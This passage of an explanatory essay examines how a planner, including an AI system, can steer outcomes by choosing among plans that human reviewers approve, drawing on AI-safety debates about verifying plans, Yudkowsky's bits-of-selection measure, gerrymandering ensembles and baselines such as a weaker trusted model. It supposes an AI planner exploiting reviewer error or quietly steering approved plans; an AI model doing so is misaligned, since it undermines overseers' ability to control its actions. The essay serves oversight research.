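# How much a planner can steer by choosing among plans that pass human review

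## What approval leaves to the planner

Plan review divides a decision between two parties. A planner, which may be a person, a firm or a computer system, searches for ways to reach a goal and submits one plan. A reviewer approves or refuses that plan but does not write plans. The planner, the reviewer or a third party then carries out the approved plan. Property developers and planning committees work this way, as do merging companies and competition authorities. Several proposals for using very capable artificial intelligence (AI) safely also have an AI system submit plans to human reviewers.

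The acceptable set is all the plans that a reviewer would approve if he saw them, including any he would approve by mistake. In most real decisions the set contains many plans, and the reviewer sees only those the planner submits. Residual steering is the influence on outcomes that the planner gets from choosing which acceptable plans to submit. Sometimes this influence is negligible, because the acceptable plans all lead to similar outcomes. In other cases it determines most of what people will later care about.

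A driver asks a navigation app for a way home. Twelve routes would get her there within five minutes of the fastest, and she would accept any of them. Four of the twelve pass a shopping centre whose owner pays the app's maker, and the app shows her one of those four. If she refuses it, the app shows her another of the four. She would have to refuse all four to see a route that avoids the shopping centre, and she has no reason to refuse any of them, since they all get her home on time. She can veto any route she dislikes, but only one at a time, and she can't choose a route the app hasn't shown her.

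### Plans from a system that does not act

Navigation software was also the model for an early proposal in AI safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research organisation, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. In his account, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its probable intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change a setting to see another. Karnofsky thought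 that a general AI could work the same way and would be far safer as a tool than as an agent.

Karnofsky's tool has two features that bear on residual steering. It shows high-scoring alternatives, so the user sees some of the acceptable options rather than just one. It also has no overarching goal of its own, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery in how it displays results. The lack of a goal answers the fear of deliberate deception, but some rule in the program still decides which option comes first, and a user who takes the top option accepts that rule's choice. When the score leaves out something that matters, the ordering settles that too. A commenter on the post illustrated this with a joke in which a program works out how to achieve "peace on earth", reports its leading plan and invites the user to press Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left.

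*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans", whoever or whatever does the choosing, rather than in the system's motives. Wentworth imagines someone asking an honest question-answering system for a plan to cure cancer. Of the enormous number of possible plans, most fail, and most of those that would work involve acquiring resources in ways that people would object to, because human values take more information to specify than success at the task. The dialogue gives two reasons why having a researcher inspect the plans and discard the bad ones may not solve the problem: he may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and he may have to read a very large number before he reaches a good one.

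Commenters disputed how widely the argument applies. One replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and pointed out that the argument keeps the same structure even though it clearly fails for chess. Another suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world. Entanglement seems to matter more for residual steering. A chess program picks among many good moves, but they all affect only the game. A plan to cure cancer involves laboratories, budgets, patients and laws, and two plans that cure the disease equally well can leave all of these in very different states.

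Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, drew the most pessimistic conclusion about review in 2022. He claimed that people could not rely on their own checking to make a powerful planner's output safe if that output was decisive, meaning strong enough to stop anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. He reasoned that such a planner searches options that people do not, so they cannot foresee what it will propose. Its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell what a plan will do by reading it. And a decisive plan is by assumption one that people could not have produced, so it draws on facts they do not know. A plan whose every effect they could trace would therefore be too weak to be decisive.

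Other researchers accept the early steps more readily than the conclusion. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) called the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than generating it. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records eight team members' responses to each of Yudkowsky's arguments. The point about the large option space was among those they agreed with most, while the point about checkable plans was among the most controversial. Both members whose comments on checkable plans were recorded disagreed with the point, one arguing that verification is easier than generation and the other rejecting the idea of a single decisive act. On the opacity of the real world, one respondent agreed strongly, and another mostly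 agreed but thought that reviewers might be able to evaluate the reasoning behind a plan when they cannot evaluate its consequences.

These are the judgements of a few specialists, none based on a test with a planner more capable than its reviewers. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces the disagreement to a belief that verifying solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than that verifying is easier than generating. A reviewer needs something close to the stronger claim to be true. Checking a proof is easier than finding it, yet mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, and Kempe was not trying to deceive them.

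### Choice among good plans and choice of missed bad ones

Even if Christiano is right and reviewers of AI plans catch everything they would object to, the planner still chooses which of the remaining plans to submit. The debate over checking covers only the planner's power to get objectionable plans past review, but the driver with her twelve routes was subject to its power to choose among acceptable ones.

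For example, a city council that wants a new hospital might set a budget, a maximum travel time and building standards, then ask a planner to propose a site. Suppose forty sites meet every requirement. Some would draw jobs and shops to the north of the city, some to the south, and some are next to land that the planner's friends own. The council has not ranked the sites on these differences, either because it never thought of them or because its members could not agree. Whichever of the forty the planner submits, the council will approve it, and will be right to do so by its own standards, because the site really is acceptable.

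The example could also include three sites with contaminated soil that the council's survey would miss. These sites belong to the acceptable set too, because the council would approve them if the planner submitted them. But a planner who submits one is using a different power, the power to choose plans that pass only because of reviewer error. Reviewer error means approving a plan that the reviewer would refuse if he understood its consequences.

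The planner was choosing among acceptable plans if the council would still approve the plan after learning all its consequences. If the council would then refuse, the planner was making use of an error. This test must use information about the plan, not the planner's motive, because a council might well reject a good site after learning that the planner's friends own the field next door.

The two powers need different remedies. A better soil survey would remove the three contaminated sites from the acceptable set but leave the planner free to choose among the other forty. To narrow that choice, the council would have to form preferences it does not yet have, or take the choice of site away from the planner. If three of the forty-three sites are contaminated, a planner who draws at random submits one of them about 7% of the time, whereas a planner who knows about the soil and wants such a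 site submits one every time. An error rate measured on ordinary submissions is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for a planner who searches for errors.

A single plan may have both a defect that the reviewer missed and many features that he saw but had no view on. The distinction between the two depends on the reviewer's standards, which can change. If the council later decides that it cares which half of the city gets the jobs, a site that passed the test of full information last year may fail it now, even though the soil and the building are the same.

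### Bits of selection

To compare cases, one needs a measure of how much choosing the planner has done. Yudkowsky proposed one in two essays of 2008, in the course of trying to define intelligence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from a set of possible outcomes and a process, the optimizer, that ranks them. Count the outcomes that the optimizer ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The result is the chance that a random draw would have done as well. Its negative logarithm to base 2 is the power of the optimizer in bits:

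bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all outcomes)

For a planner, the outcomes are the plans in the acceptable set, ranked by the planner's own preferences. Suppose the set holds 1,024 plans. If the planner submits its favourite, one plan in 1,024 is at least as good, so it has exerted −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits of selection, equivalent to halving the set ten times. If it submits its third choice, the fraction is 3/1,024 and the selection falls to 8.4 bits. A planner that chose at random would average about 1.4 bits because some draws are lucky, so a score of one or two bits is not a sign of steering.

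Because bits add, the reviewer's share of the selection can be compared with the planner's. Suppose 1,048,576 plans are feasible and the reviewer's standards admit 1,024 of them. The standards narrow the field by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits, and the planner's choice of one plan narrows it by another 10 bits. By this measure, the reviewer and the planner contribute equally to the selection, even though the reviewer could veto any plan.

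The measure needs two inputs that a reviewer may not have. One is the planner's ranking of the possible plans. Someone who flips a coin thirty times gets a sequence that had about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how an observer could know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. Similarly, two planners may submit the same hospital site, one because it was the favourite of 1,024 and the other because it came first in the alphabet. Only the first has exerted 10 bits towards its own ends, but a reviewer can't tell this from the submitted plans. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the ranking from part of the evidence and testing it on the rest, which requires more than one decision.

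The other input is a prior measure, which gives the probability of each outcome with no optimizer. Weighting every plan equally is the simplest choice but often a poor one, and the central dispute over electoral maps has been what counts as unsteered. Yudkowsky noted a related difficulty, which is that people treat solutions that are obvious to them as if they took no optimization to find, so the same plan looks highly selected to one observer and hardly selected to another.

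Even with both inputs, a count of bits is weak evidence that anyone steered. A commenter under the essay objected that the measure repeats a mistake familiar from significance tests, because it considers only how unlikely the result would be without an optimizer. If every optimizer in the field exerts at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against one, although chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times. The measure also underestimates the power of a planner who predicts better than the observer. *Optimization* extends it to plans with uncertain results by counting how many plans have at least as high an expected value for the optimizer, but calculates those values from the observer's probabilities.

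### Why the number of plans is not enough

Another objection in the same comments was that the measure seems to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. This is its main defect as a measure of residual steering. A ranking records which plan comes first but not by how much, so the number of bits can rise without any change in what happens to the world.

The count doesn't capture spread, which is how much the consequences of acceptable plans differ. Suppose the planner's gain from each plan, measured on whatever scale it cares about, follows a normal distribution over the acceptable set. The expected advantage of the best of *N* plans over an average plan, measured in standard deviations, then depends only on *N*. It is about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 plans and about 4.9 for 1,000,000. Multiplying the number of plans by 1,000 therefore doubles the number of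 bits and increases the planner's expected gain by about half.

The gain grows slowly with the number of plans because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster. For large sets, it grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*), where *N* is the number of plans. Doubling the standard deviation, by contrast, doubles the gain. A planner with 1,000 plans and twice the spread gains 6.5 of the original standard deviations, well above what a million plans offer at the original spread. Matching that gain without the extra spread would take around 12 billion plans.

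The number of plans matters again when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal curve. One example is a Pareto distribution in which gains of at least twice a given size are one eighth as common as gains of at least that size. Its standard deviation is finite, so it can be compared with the normal case.

| Acceptable plans | Bits of selection | Best plan, normal gains | Best plan, heavy-tailed gains |
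|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 155 |

The last two columns give the expected gain over an average plan, in standard deviations. Going from a thousand plans to a million adds 1.6 to the gain under the normal curve. Under the heavy-tailed curve, it multiplies the gain by eleven, because the larger set is likely to contain a plan far beyond any in the smaller one. Which column applies varies by field and has to be determined empirically. Effects that compound or spread, such as the growth of a company or the course of an epidemic, may well have heavy tails.

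All these figures assume that the planner knows its gain from each plan exactly. If it has to predict its gains, and the predictions and true gains are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, it keeps half of the benefit, or 1.6 standard deviations from 1,000 plans. The same rule applies to effects on other people. If the planner's gain has a correlation of 0.1 with some harm to the public, and both are normally distributed, the planner's favourite among 1,000 plans carries on average 0.32 standard deviations more of that harm than a typical acceptable plan. This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend the harm or represent it. If the correlation is zero, the public is on average no worse off, however many plans the planner chooses from.

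Two extreme cases show that the number of acceptable plans doesn't determine how much their outcomes differ. In the first, the council will accept only two hospital sites, one in the north of the city and one in the south. Choosing between them is 1 bit of selection, but it decides where several thousand people will work and which districts will grow for decades. In the second, the site and the building are fixed, and the planner has a million drafts of the proposal that differ only in wording, so the city gets the same hospital whichever draft it submits. If the planner ranks the drafts by their prose, with no ties, and submits its favourite, it exerts about 20 bits. If it ranks them all equally, the fraction in Yudkowsky's formula is one, and it exerts none.

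The reviewer's standards affect how much the outcomes of acceptable plans can differ, as well as how many plans are acceptable. If a council refuses any site more than twenty minutes from the city centre, the planner can't exceed that travel time, however many sites there are to choose from. Such limits apply only to consequences that the council checks and can predict. In all other respects, acceptable plans can differ as much as any feasible plans do, and if the outcomes have heavy tails, the review doesn't remove them.

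## Electoral maps and the problem of the baseline

A count of bits needs a baseline, meaning a choice or a distribution of choices that is treated as unsteered. Researchers who study redistricting in the United States have spent years trying to construct one. Each state elects its members of the House of Representatives from single-member districts and redraws the boundaries after the census every ten years. In many states the legislature draws the map, so the majority party is the planner. The courts are the reviewer, and they can strike down a map that breaks the rules on equal population, contiguity or minority representation, but they don't normally choose among the maps that comply.

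A party that uses this freedom to win extra seats is gerrymandering. It packs some of the other party's voters into a few districts that they win overwhelmingly, and cracks the rest by spreading them over many districts that they narrowly lose. In 2012 Democratic candidates for Congress in North Carolina won more than half the votes but only four of the thirteen seats. Gerrymandering could explain that, and so could geography. When Democrats live close together in cities, they win their districts by wide margins and leave few Democratic voters in other districts, even if the mapmaker ignores party.

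Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what maps drawn without regard to party would have produced. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) credits the political scientists Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden with the idea of drawing many such maps with a random process. Researchers now call such a collection of maps an ensemble.

### Drawing legal maps at random

Herschlag, Kang and colleagues, including the mathematician Jonathan Mattingly, built an ensemble of North Carolina district maps in *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (2018). They treated the state as a network of 2,692 small voting areas, roughly precincts, with a link between any two that share a border. A map assigns each area to one of thirteen districts. There are too many possible maps to list, so the group used a Markov chain, a random walk in which each map is a small change to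 the one before. The procedure has six steps.

1. Give every map a penalty *J*, a weighted sum of four faults: unequal populations, straggling shapes, split counties, and too few African-American voters in two districts to affect who wins there. The criteria came mainly from a bill that the state's House passed in 2015 but that never became law.
2. Pick at random a border between two precincts in different districts, and propose moving one precinct into the other's district.
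3. Accept or reject the move. Apart from a small correction for the number of borders available, the program accepts any move that lowers the penalty, and accepts a move that raises it with a probability of e^(−β × increase in *J*). It rejects any move that breaks a district in two. A walk under these rules, if it runs long enough, visits each map with a probability proportional to e^(−β*J*).
4. Vary β, which sets how strictly the program enforces the criteria. It stays at zero for 40,000 accepted moves so that the map can change freely, rises to one over the next 60,000, and stays there for 20,000 more. The program then saves the map and repeats the process.
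5. Discard maps that fall short of fixed minimum standards, such as populations within 1% of the ideal. About 16% of the maps passed, which left 24,518.
6. Add up the votes that people actually cast in each precinct in a past election and see who would have won each district. This assumes that people vote for a party, whoever its candidate is.

Election results enter only at the last step, so the seat counts reflect the criteria and where voters live.

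| Democratic seats out of 13 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, using 2012 votes | 0 | 0 | 89 | 2,875 | 9,455 | 9,690 | 2,288 | 121 |
| Maps, using 2016 votes | 1 | 162 | 6,861 | 13,510 | 3,881 | 103 | 0 | 0 |

The legislature enacted one map for 2012 and another for 2016. Both give the Democrats four seats on the 2012 votes and three on the 2016 votes. Only 0.4% of the maps in the ensemble give them four or fewer seats on the 2012 votes, and 0.7% give them three or fewer on the 2016 votes. If the planner ranks maps by the number of Republican seats, these fractions amount to 8.1 and 7.2 bits of selection. The average map in the ensemble gives the Democrats 6.5 seats on the 2012 votes and 4.9 on the 2016 votes, about two and a half and two more than the enacted maps do.

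The seat totals do not show all of the engineering. When districts are ranked from most Republican to most Democratic on the 2012 votes, the average Democratic share in the ensemble rises gradually, with 57.2% in the tenth district and 59.5% in the eleventh. In the 2012 map, it jumps from 50.1% in the tenth to 74.4% in the eleventh. Both enacted maps also scored higher than every map in the ensemble on the group's index of packing and cracking. A sample of 24,518 maps cannot measure more than about 14.6 bits of selection, so it shows that the selection was strong but not how strong.

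Two further comparisons support the finding. In 2016 a panel of ten retired judges, five from each party, drew a map under the same bill's criteria without looking at election data. Their map gives the Democrats six seats on the 2012 votes and four on the 2016 votes, as do 39% and 28% of the ensemble, respectively. Herschlag and colleagues also compared the judges' map and the two enacted maps with about 2,500 close variants of each, in which no district differed from the original by more than 40 precincts. The enacted maps were markedly more packed and cracked than their variants, whereas the judges' map was in the middle of its variants. If a map loses its partisan advantage under almost any small change, whoever drew it was probably searching for that advantage.

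### How far a search can move the seats

A random sample of maps shows what is typical, but a planner will search for the map that best serves its purpose. Cannon and colleagues (2020) developed a simple search method in *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*. It runs a Markov chain for a short burst of steps, restarts from the most extreme map it found, and repeats this thousands of times. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024) used bursts of ten steps in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* to look for the most seats each party could win in six states, holding the votes from one past election fixed. In a two-party count, the Republican maximum also gives the Democratic minimum.

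| State | House seats | Democratic seats across all maps found | Democratic seats with the efficiency gap within 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 9 | 8 to 9 | not tested |
| Oklahoma | 5 | 0 to 2 | not tested |
| Oregon | 5 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Michigan | 13 | 1 to 10 | 5 to 8 |
| Pennsylvania | 18 | 3 to 11 | 7 to 9 |
| Texas | 36 | 2 to 16 | 6 to 13 |

With the same votes, the choice of map could shift nine of Michigan's thirteen seats and fourteen of Texas's thirty-six between parties. The lawful range is narrower, because the search required only that districts be connected and have populations within 5% of the ideal. It relied on the sampler's built-in preference for compact shapes and applied no rules about counties or minority voters. However, it may have missed some extreme maps that are lawful.

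Massachusetts also has a huge number of possible maps, yet the search could move only one seat. Republican voters there are spread so evenly that none of 5,000 maps generated without a partisan aim contained a Republican district. A mapmaker in Massachusetts could exert as many bits of selection as one in Texas and gain almost no seats.

In the last column of the table, the reviewer also requires an efficiency gap within 8%. The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes. A vote is wasted if it went to a loser or was more than a winner needed. This limit halves the range in Texas and leaves only one result in Oregon. Two of the other three tests in the study narrowed the Texas range almost as much, but the third, the mean-median difference, had very little effect. It compares a party's vote share in the middle district with its average share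 across districts, and limiting it reduced the maximum for either party in only one of the eighteen congressional and state legislative maps. For both chambers of Pennsylvania's state legislature, Ratliff and colleagues found maps that passed all four tests and gave the Democrats the most seats of any in the search. A fixed test narrows the planner's choice only where it tracks the outcome the planner wants, and a planner who knows the test can search among the plans that pass it.

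Cannon and colleagues were confident that comparison with a neutral ensemble would show extreme maps to be outliers, even if a single test number did not, but this depends on having a neutral ensemble.

### What a map is extreme compared with

Herschlag and colleagues acknowledge that they have no grounds for calling their distribution the correct one. The law does not specify how compact districts must be, or whether a map that barely complies should count as much as one that complies easily. When they varied the weights, the thresholds, the measure of compactness and the starting map, the results hardly changed.

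An earlier ensemble gave a higher average. Mattingly and Vaughn (2014), in *Redistricting and the Will of the People*, drew just over 300 maps of North Carolina under criteria that did not include minority representation. With the 2012 votes, the maps gave Democrats an average of 7.6 seats, and none gave them four or fewer. Both studies find the enacted map extreme, but the Democrats' shortfall is 3.6 seats when measured against the 2014 average and 2.5 against the later one.

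The choice of sampling program also matters. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*, warned that conclusions from an ensemble depend heavily on the distribution it is drawn from, and introduced a faster sampler, ReCom. ReCom merges two neighbouring districts instead of moving one precinct at a time. It then draws a random spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the merged precincts without forming a loop, and cuts the tree at a link that leaves two parts of nearly equal population. A district whose precincts can be joined by many different trees is more likely to appear, and such districts tend to be compact, so ReCom has a convenient built-in preference for compactness that no legislature voted for.

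No one knows exactly how strong the preference is, either. According to *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022), mathematicians have no formula for the distribution that ReCom samples when a state has more than two districts. The same paper offers a modified version that weights each map by exactly the product of its districts' tree counts, but it takes much longer to run. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026) describes newer samplers that rely less on trees, and says researchers are still studying which distributions a program can sample well.

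Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, measured how much these choices matter. They built 315 ensembles of 20,000 maps each, covering three legislative chambers in each of seven states, and varied the sampler's settings. Changing the permitted population difference had almost no effect. A stronger preference for keeping counties whole moved the average number of Democratic seats by up to 0.74, in North Carolina's 120-seat lower house. This preference helped the Democrats in some states and hurt them in others. These shifts are too small to make a map that is several seats from the average look typical. But all 315 ensembles come from one family of samplers, so they probably understate how far apart two reasonable baselines can be.

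A dispute over Pennsylvania's 203-seat House produced a much larger gap. The Democrats' expert witness, Kosuke Imai, presented an ensemble centred on 107 Democratic seats, while the Republicans' expert, Michael Barber, presented one centred on 97. The two distributions did not overlap. Yet the experts almost agreed about the disputed map, a preliminary plan by the state's redistricting commission, which Imai scored at 106 Democratic seats and Barber at 107. The plan was therefore typical by Imai's baseline but gave the Democrats ten more seats than Barber's.

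Dingus, Zhu and Gonatas (2022), in *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses*, tried to reproduce both results with public software. Part of the difference came from how the experts counted wins. Imai calculated the seats for each past election and took the average, whereas Barber first added up the votes from all the elections. If a party wins a district by 51 to 49 in four elections and loses it by 20 to 80 in the fifth, it has won four times out of five, but the pooled votes give the district to its opponent. Dingus and colleagues came close to Imai's figure but could not reproduce Barber's 97, since their simulations with pooled votes gave about 100 to 105 seats. They also found that chains starting from a Republican proposal gave 1.5 to 2.5 fewer Democratic seats than chains starting from the commission's maps, which suggests that the results still depended partly on the starting map.

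### The Supreme Court and the missing standard

In *Rucho et al. v. Common Cause et al* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether federal judges could use evidence of this kind. The case combined challenges to a Republican map in North Carolina and a Democratic one in Maryland. The Court held, by five votes to four, that claims of partisan gerrymandering are political questions beyond the reach of federal courts (SCOTUSblog, *Rucho v. Common Cause*).

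The challengers proposed a baseline drawn from the state's own districting criteria. They would generate maps that meet those criteria and measure how far the enacted map lies from the rest. According to the summary of the ruling reproduced by FindLaw, using a state's criteria this way would be "indeterminate and arbitrary". Chief Justice John Roberts objected that such criteria vary between states and from year to year, so the same degree of partisanship could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. He added that even an agreed baseline would not tell a judge how much deviation is too much. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, saw relying on state criteria as an advantage because it kept the judges' own ideas of fairness out of the comparison. She also thought that courts could identify the worst outliers without fixing an exact limit.

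North Carolina's criteria for its 2016 map included one headed "Partisan Advantage", which aimed to fix in advance how many seats each party would win. An ensemble that obeyed this rule would have made the enacted map look ordinary. Kagan's version of the baseline left the rule out, and Herschlag and colleagues avoided it by using the criteria from the unratified bill. Both choices are sensible, but in each case someone other than the planner decided which of the planner's stated aims were legitimate.

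The ruling left state courts free to act under state constitutions. Later in 2019 a North Carolina court struck down the state's legislative maps on that basis, but the state's supreme court ended such challenges there in 2023. As of 2026, according to the online reference PolicyRisk, *Rucho* still bars federal claims of partisan gerrymandering, and state courts may still hear them under state law. Whether an ensemble has any legal force therefore depends on the state.

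### Random tries and the attempts to replace them

The definition of optimization in bits has the same gap. In one popular version, a one-in-a-million solution is one that would take a million random tries to equal. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked in *How to measure optimisation power* what counts as a random try. For an electoral map, it could mean assigning every precinct to a district at random. This would almost never produce connected districts, so any legal map would score an enormous number of bits. If a try instead means one run of ReCom, most legal maps score hardly any.

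Armstrong also made the familiar objection that bits don't measure how good a solution is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. Some commenters attributed this to the problem being solved rather than to a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, another hundred bits of search will improve the result very little, however capable the searcher is.

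*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a fix for each objection. It replaces random tries with a default distribution, which describes what people expect to happen if they do nothing or take some standard action. Bits then measure how unlikely an equally good outcome was under that default. This makes the definition precise, as long as somebody supplies the default.

The post tries to account for how good an outcome is by using utilities, numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another. A utility scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so a sound measure must not depend on either. One candidate is the share of the default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the zero or unit doesn't affect this share, but it does depend on which outcome is worst,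 so adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening changes the score. Another candidate, based on work by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities, but the resulting number of bits changes with the unit. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

A commenter went further and argued that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a measure that reflects this must already contain an account of what makes things easy or hard. Redistricting supports the commenter's claim. Once there is an ensemble, the arithmetic takes a few lines, and most of the expert effort goes into defending the ensemble.

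### Baselines for an AI planner

An AI planner raises the same question, but there is less law to help answer it. Suppose an AI system proposes a site for the city hospital in the earlier example. Twenty of the forty acceptable sites are in the north and twenty are in the south, and the system picks one in the north. To tell whether it steered the choice, the council needs to know how often a planner that wasn't steering would pick a northern site.

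The simplest baseline is a uniform draw, in which every acceptable plan is equally likely. A northern site then has a probability of one half, and choosing the north counts as 1 bit. This assumes that someone can list the plans and that each entry on the list deserves equal weight. If every northern site allows nine layouts for the car park and every southern site only one, 180 of the 200 plans are in the north. Choosing the north then scores 0.15 bits and choosing the south 3.3, although nothing that the council cares about has changed. Redistricting at least has precincts as fixed building blocks, but a plan written in ordinary language has no such units, so the result depends on how finely someone divides it up. Anyone who wanted to remove the planner's influence by drawing plans at random would first have to decide what counts as a separate plan and how much weight each one gets.

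The plans that human planners would propose are a more natural standard, and this standard worked well with the panel of retired judges in North Carolina. The panel was balanced, had published criteria and did not see election data. Without such safeguards, human proposals reflect the proposers' interests, and human mapmakers drew the maps that the ensemble exposed. People are also slow, and one panel produces one map, which can show that a moderate result is achievable but not how unusual an extreme one is. And if the AI is used because it finds plans that people would not, its best plans will fall outside the range of human proposals whether or not it is steering.

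The council could ask a weaker AI model that it has reason to trust for a thousand hospital plans and count how many are in the north, as the Duke researchers counted seats. ReCom already fills this role in redistricting. It is a simple program with public code that draws thousands of maps without using partisan data. The approach assumes that the weaker model is competent at the task and has no tilt of its own. Its tilt may be modest, as it was when Tapp and colleagues varied the sampler's settings, but someone has to measure it for each kind of task. Incompetence is harder to correct for. The weaker model might propose only vacant sites, all of them in the south, while the stronger one finds that the city could convert a northern factory at half the cost. The northern plan would then have a baseline probability of zero and an unlimited number of bits, and the council would penalise the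 planner for doing its job well.

The council might instead ask several independent planners and treat the spread of their answers as normal. This needs no weaker model, and it works if the planners' interests and mistakes are unrelated. But AI systems that learned from much the same text, or that come from one developer, may share a preference for the north, which comparing them would not reveal. A comparison among five planners also can't register more than about 2.3 bits of selection. The two experts in Pennsylvania were independent enough, but their interests were opposed, and almost any plan between their baselines could have passed as normal by one or the other.

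The last candidate baseline is no plan at all. This is one reading of the default distribution in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, and it is close to Armstrong's suggestion of measuring how far a plan departs from the status quo. The reviewer has to predict what would happen without a plan and treat that future as neutral. All forty hospital sites differ greatly from having no hospital, so most of the measured change is what the council asked for, and very little of it reflects the choice between north and south. The status quo may also contain earlier steering. Pennsylvania adopted a congressional map that an expert drew as a "least change" version of the previous one. The same approach in North Carolina would have carried over much of the packing from 2012. This baseline is more useful for detecting side effects unrelated to the task. If approving a hospital plan would also give the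 planner control of the city's power supply, comparing it with no plan would show that immediately.

The weaker trusted model seems the most practical of the five, because the reviewer can sample it with little compute and inspect how it works. A result based on it deserves confidence only if it holds when the reviewer changes the prompt, settings and model, as the North Carolina result held under different weights and starting maps. The comparison with close variants would also carry over from maps to plans, and it doesn't require a distribution over all acceptable plans. A reviewer could make many small changes to a submitted plan, discard any that make it unacceptable, and check whether the planner's advantage nearly always shrinks.

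All of these tests require the reviewer to know which outcome to count. In redistricting, everyone knows that parties want seats, and reviewers can use precinct votes to count them. An AI planner may favour something nobody knows about, or nothing at all. A reviewer who checks a hospital plan against a hundred unrelated outcomes should expect about one to fall in the most extreme 1% even if the planner chose blindly.

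## Analyses of the same data that all pass review

Redistricting software can draw thousands of maps because a map has an exact definition, in which every precinct belongs to one district. Some problems are defined even more tightly, so a program can count every acceptable plan. Most work that people would give an AI planner has no such definition. For that kind of work, the best evidence on how much acceptable answers differ comes from experiments in which many analysts received the same data and question.

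### Counting every valid plan

Automated planning is a branch of AI in which a problem consists of a list of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a fixed set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold first, and effects, which change some of the facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) introduced Planalyst, a tool that counts all plans up to a given length. It translates the problem into a logical formula with exactly one solution for each plan, then converts the formula into a form whose solutions a computer can count without listing them.

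Speck and colleagues give the example of a disorganised researcher who has to give a conference talk. She can wake up, get ready, go to the conference and give the talk, or she can skip getting ready. Those are the only two plans of at most four steps. The other three actions occur in both plans, so only getting ready is optional. They call an optional action a facet. Under standard assumptions, finding out whether an action is optional is much easier than counting plans. A user can also fix one optional action and check how many others remain optional.

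The group tested Planalyst on 1,094 problems from planning competitions. With the length limit set at the best known length for each problem, Planalyst counted the plans for 335 of them within the time allowed. Among the problems whose plans the tested programs could count, the median number of plans was over 100 and the maximum was over 10¹⁵. When the limit was 50% higher, the median was over a million and the maximum over 10²¹. The length limit acts as the reviewer's standard, and relaxing it by half raised the median by about 13 bits. This probably understates the growth, because the programs could handle fewer problems at the higher limit, and the ones they missed are likely to have had the most plans.

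Such counts give the exact number of acceptable plans, but they don't measure how much the plans differ. If a task requires ten actions that can come in any order, there are 3,628,800 plans, all with the same result. Because they all use the same actions, the number of facets is zero, which describes the planner's influence better than the number of plans does.

Nobody can do the same for a task such as "reduce hospital waiting times". A manager could hire surgeons, pay private clinics, ask family doctors to refer fewer patients, or change the date on which a wait officially begins. Nobody has a complete list of possible actions or knows all the effects of any of them. The goal could mean the average wait, the longest wait or the number of patients who wait more than some limit. The reviewer judges the plan when he sees it, and he may not be able to write down his standard beforehand. Someone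 could build a formal model of the hospital and have Planalyst count its plans, but they would already have made many of the important choices by deciding which actions to include.

### Twenty-nine teams and one question

Even if nobody can list the acceptable set, researchers can sample it by giving the same task to many competent people who work separately. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues recruited 29 teams to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team received the same records, which covered 2,053 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers.

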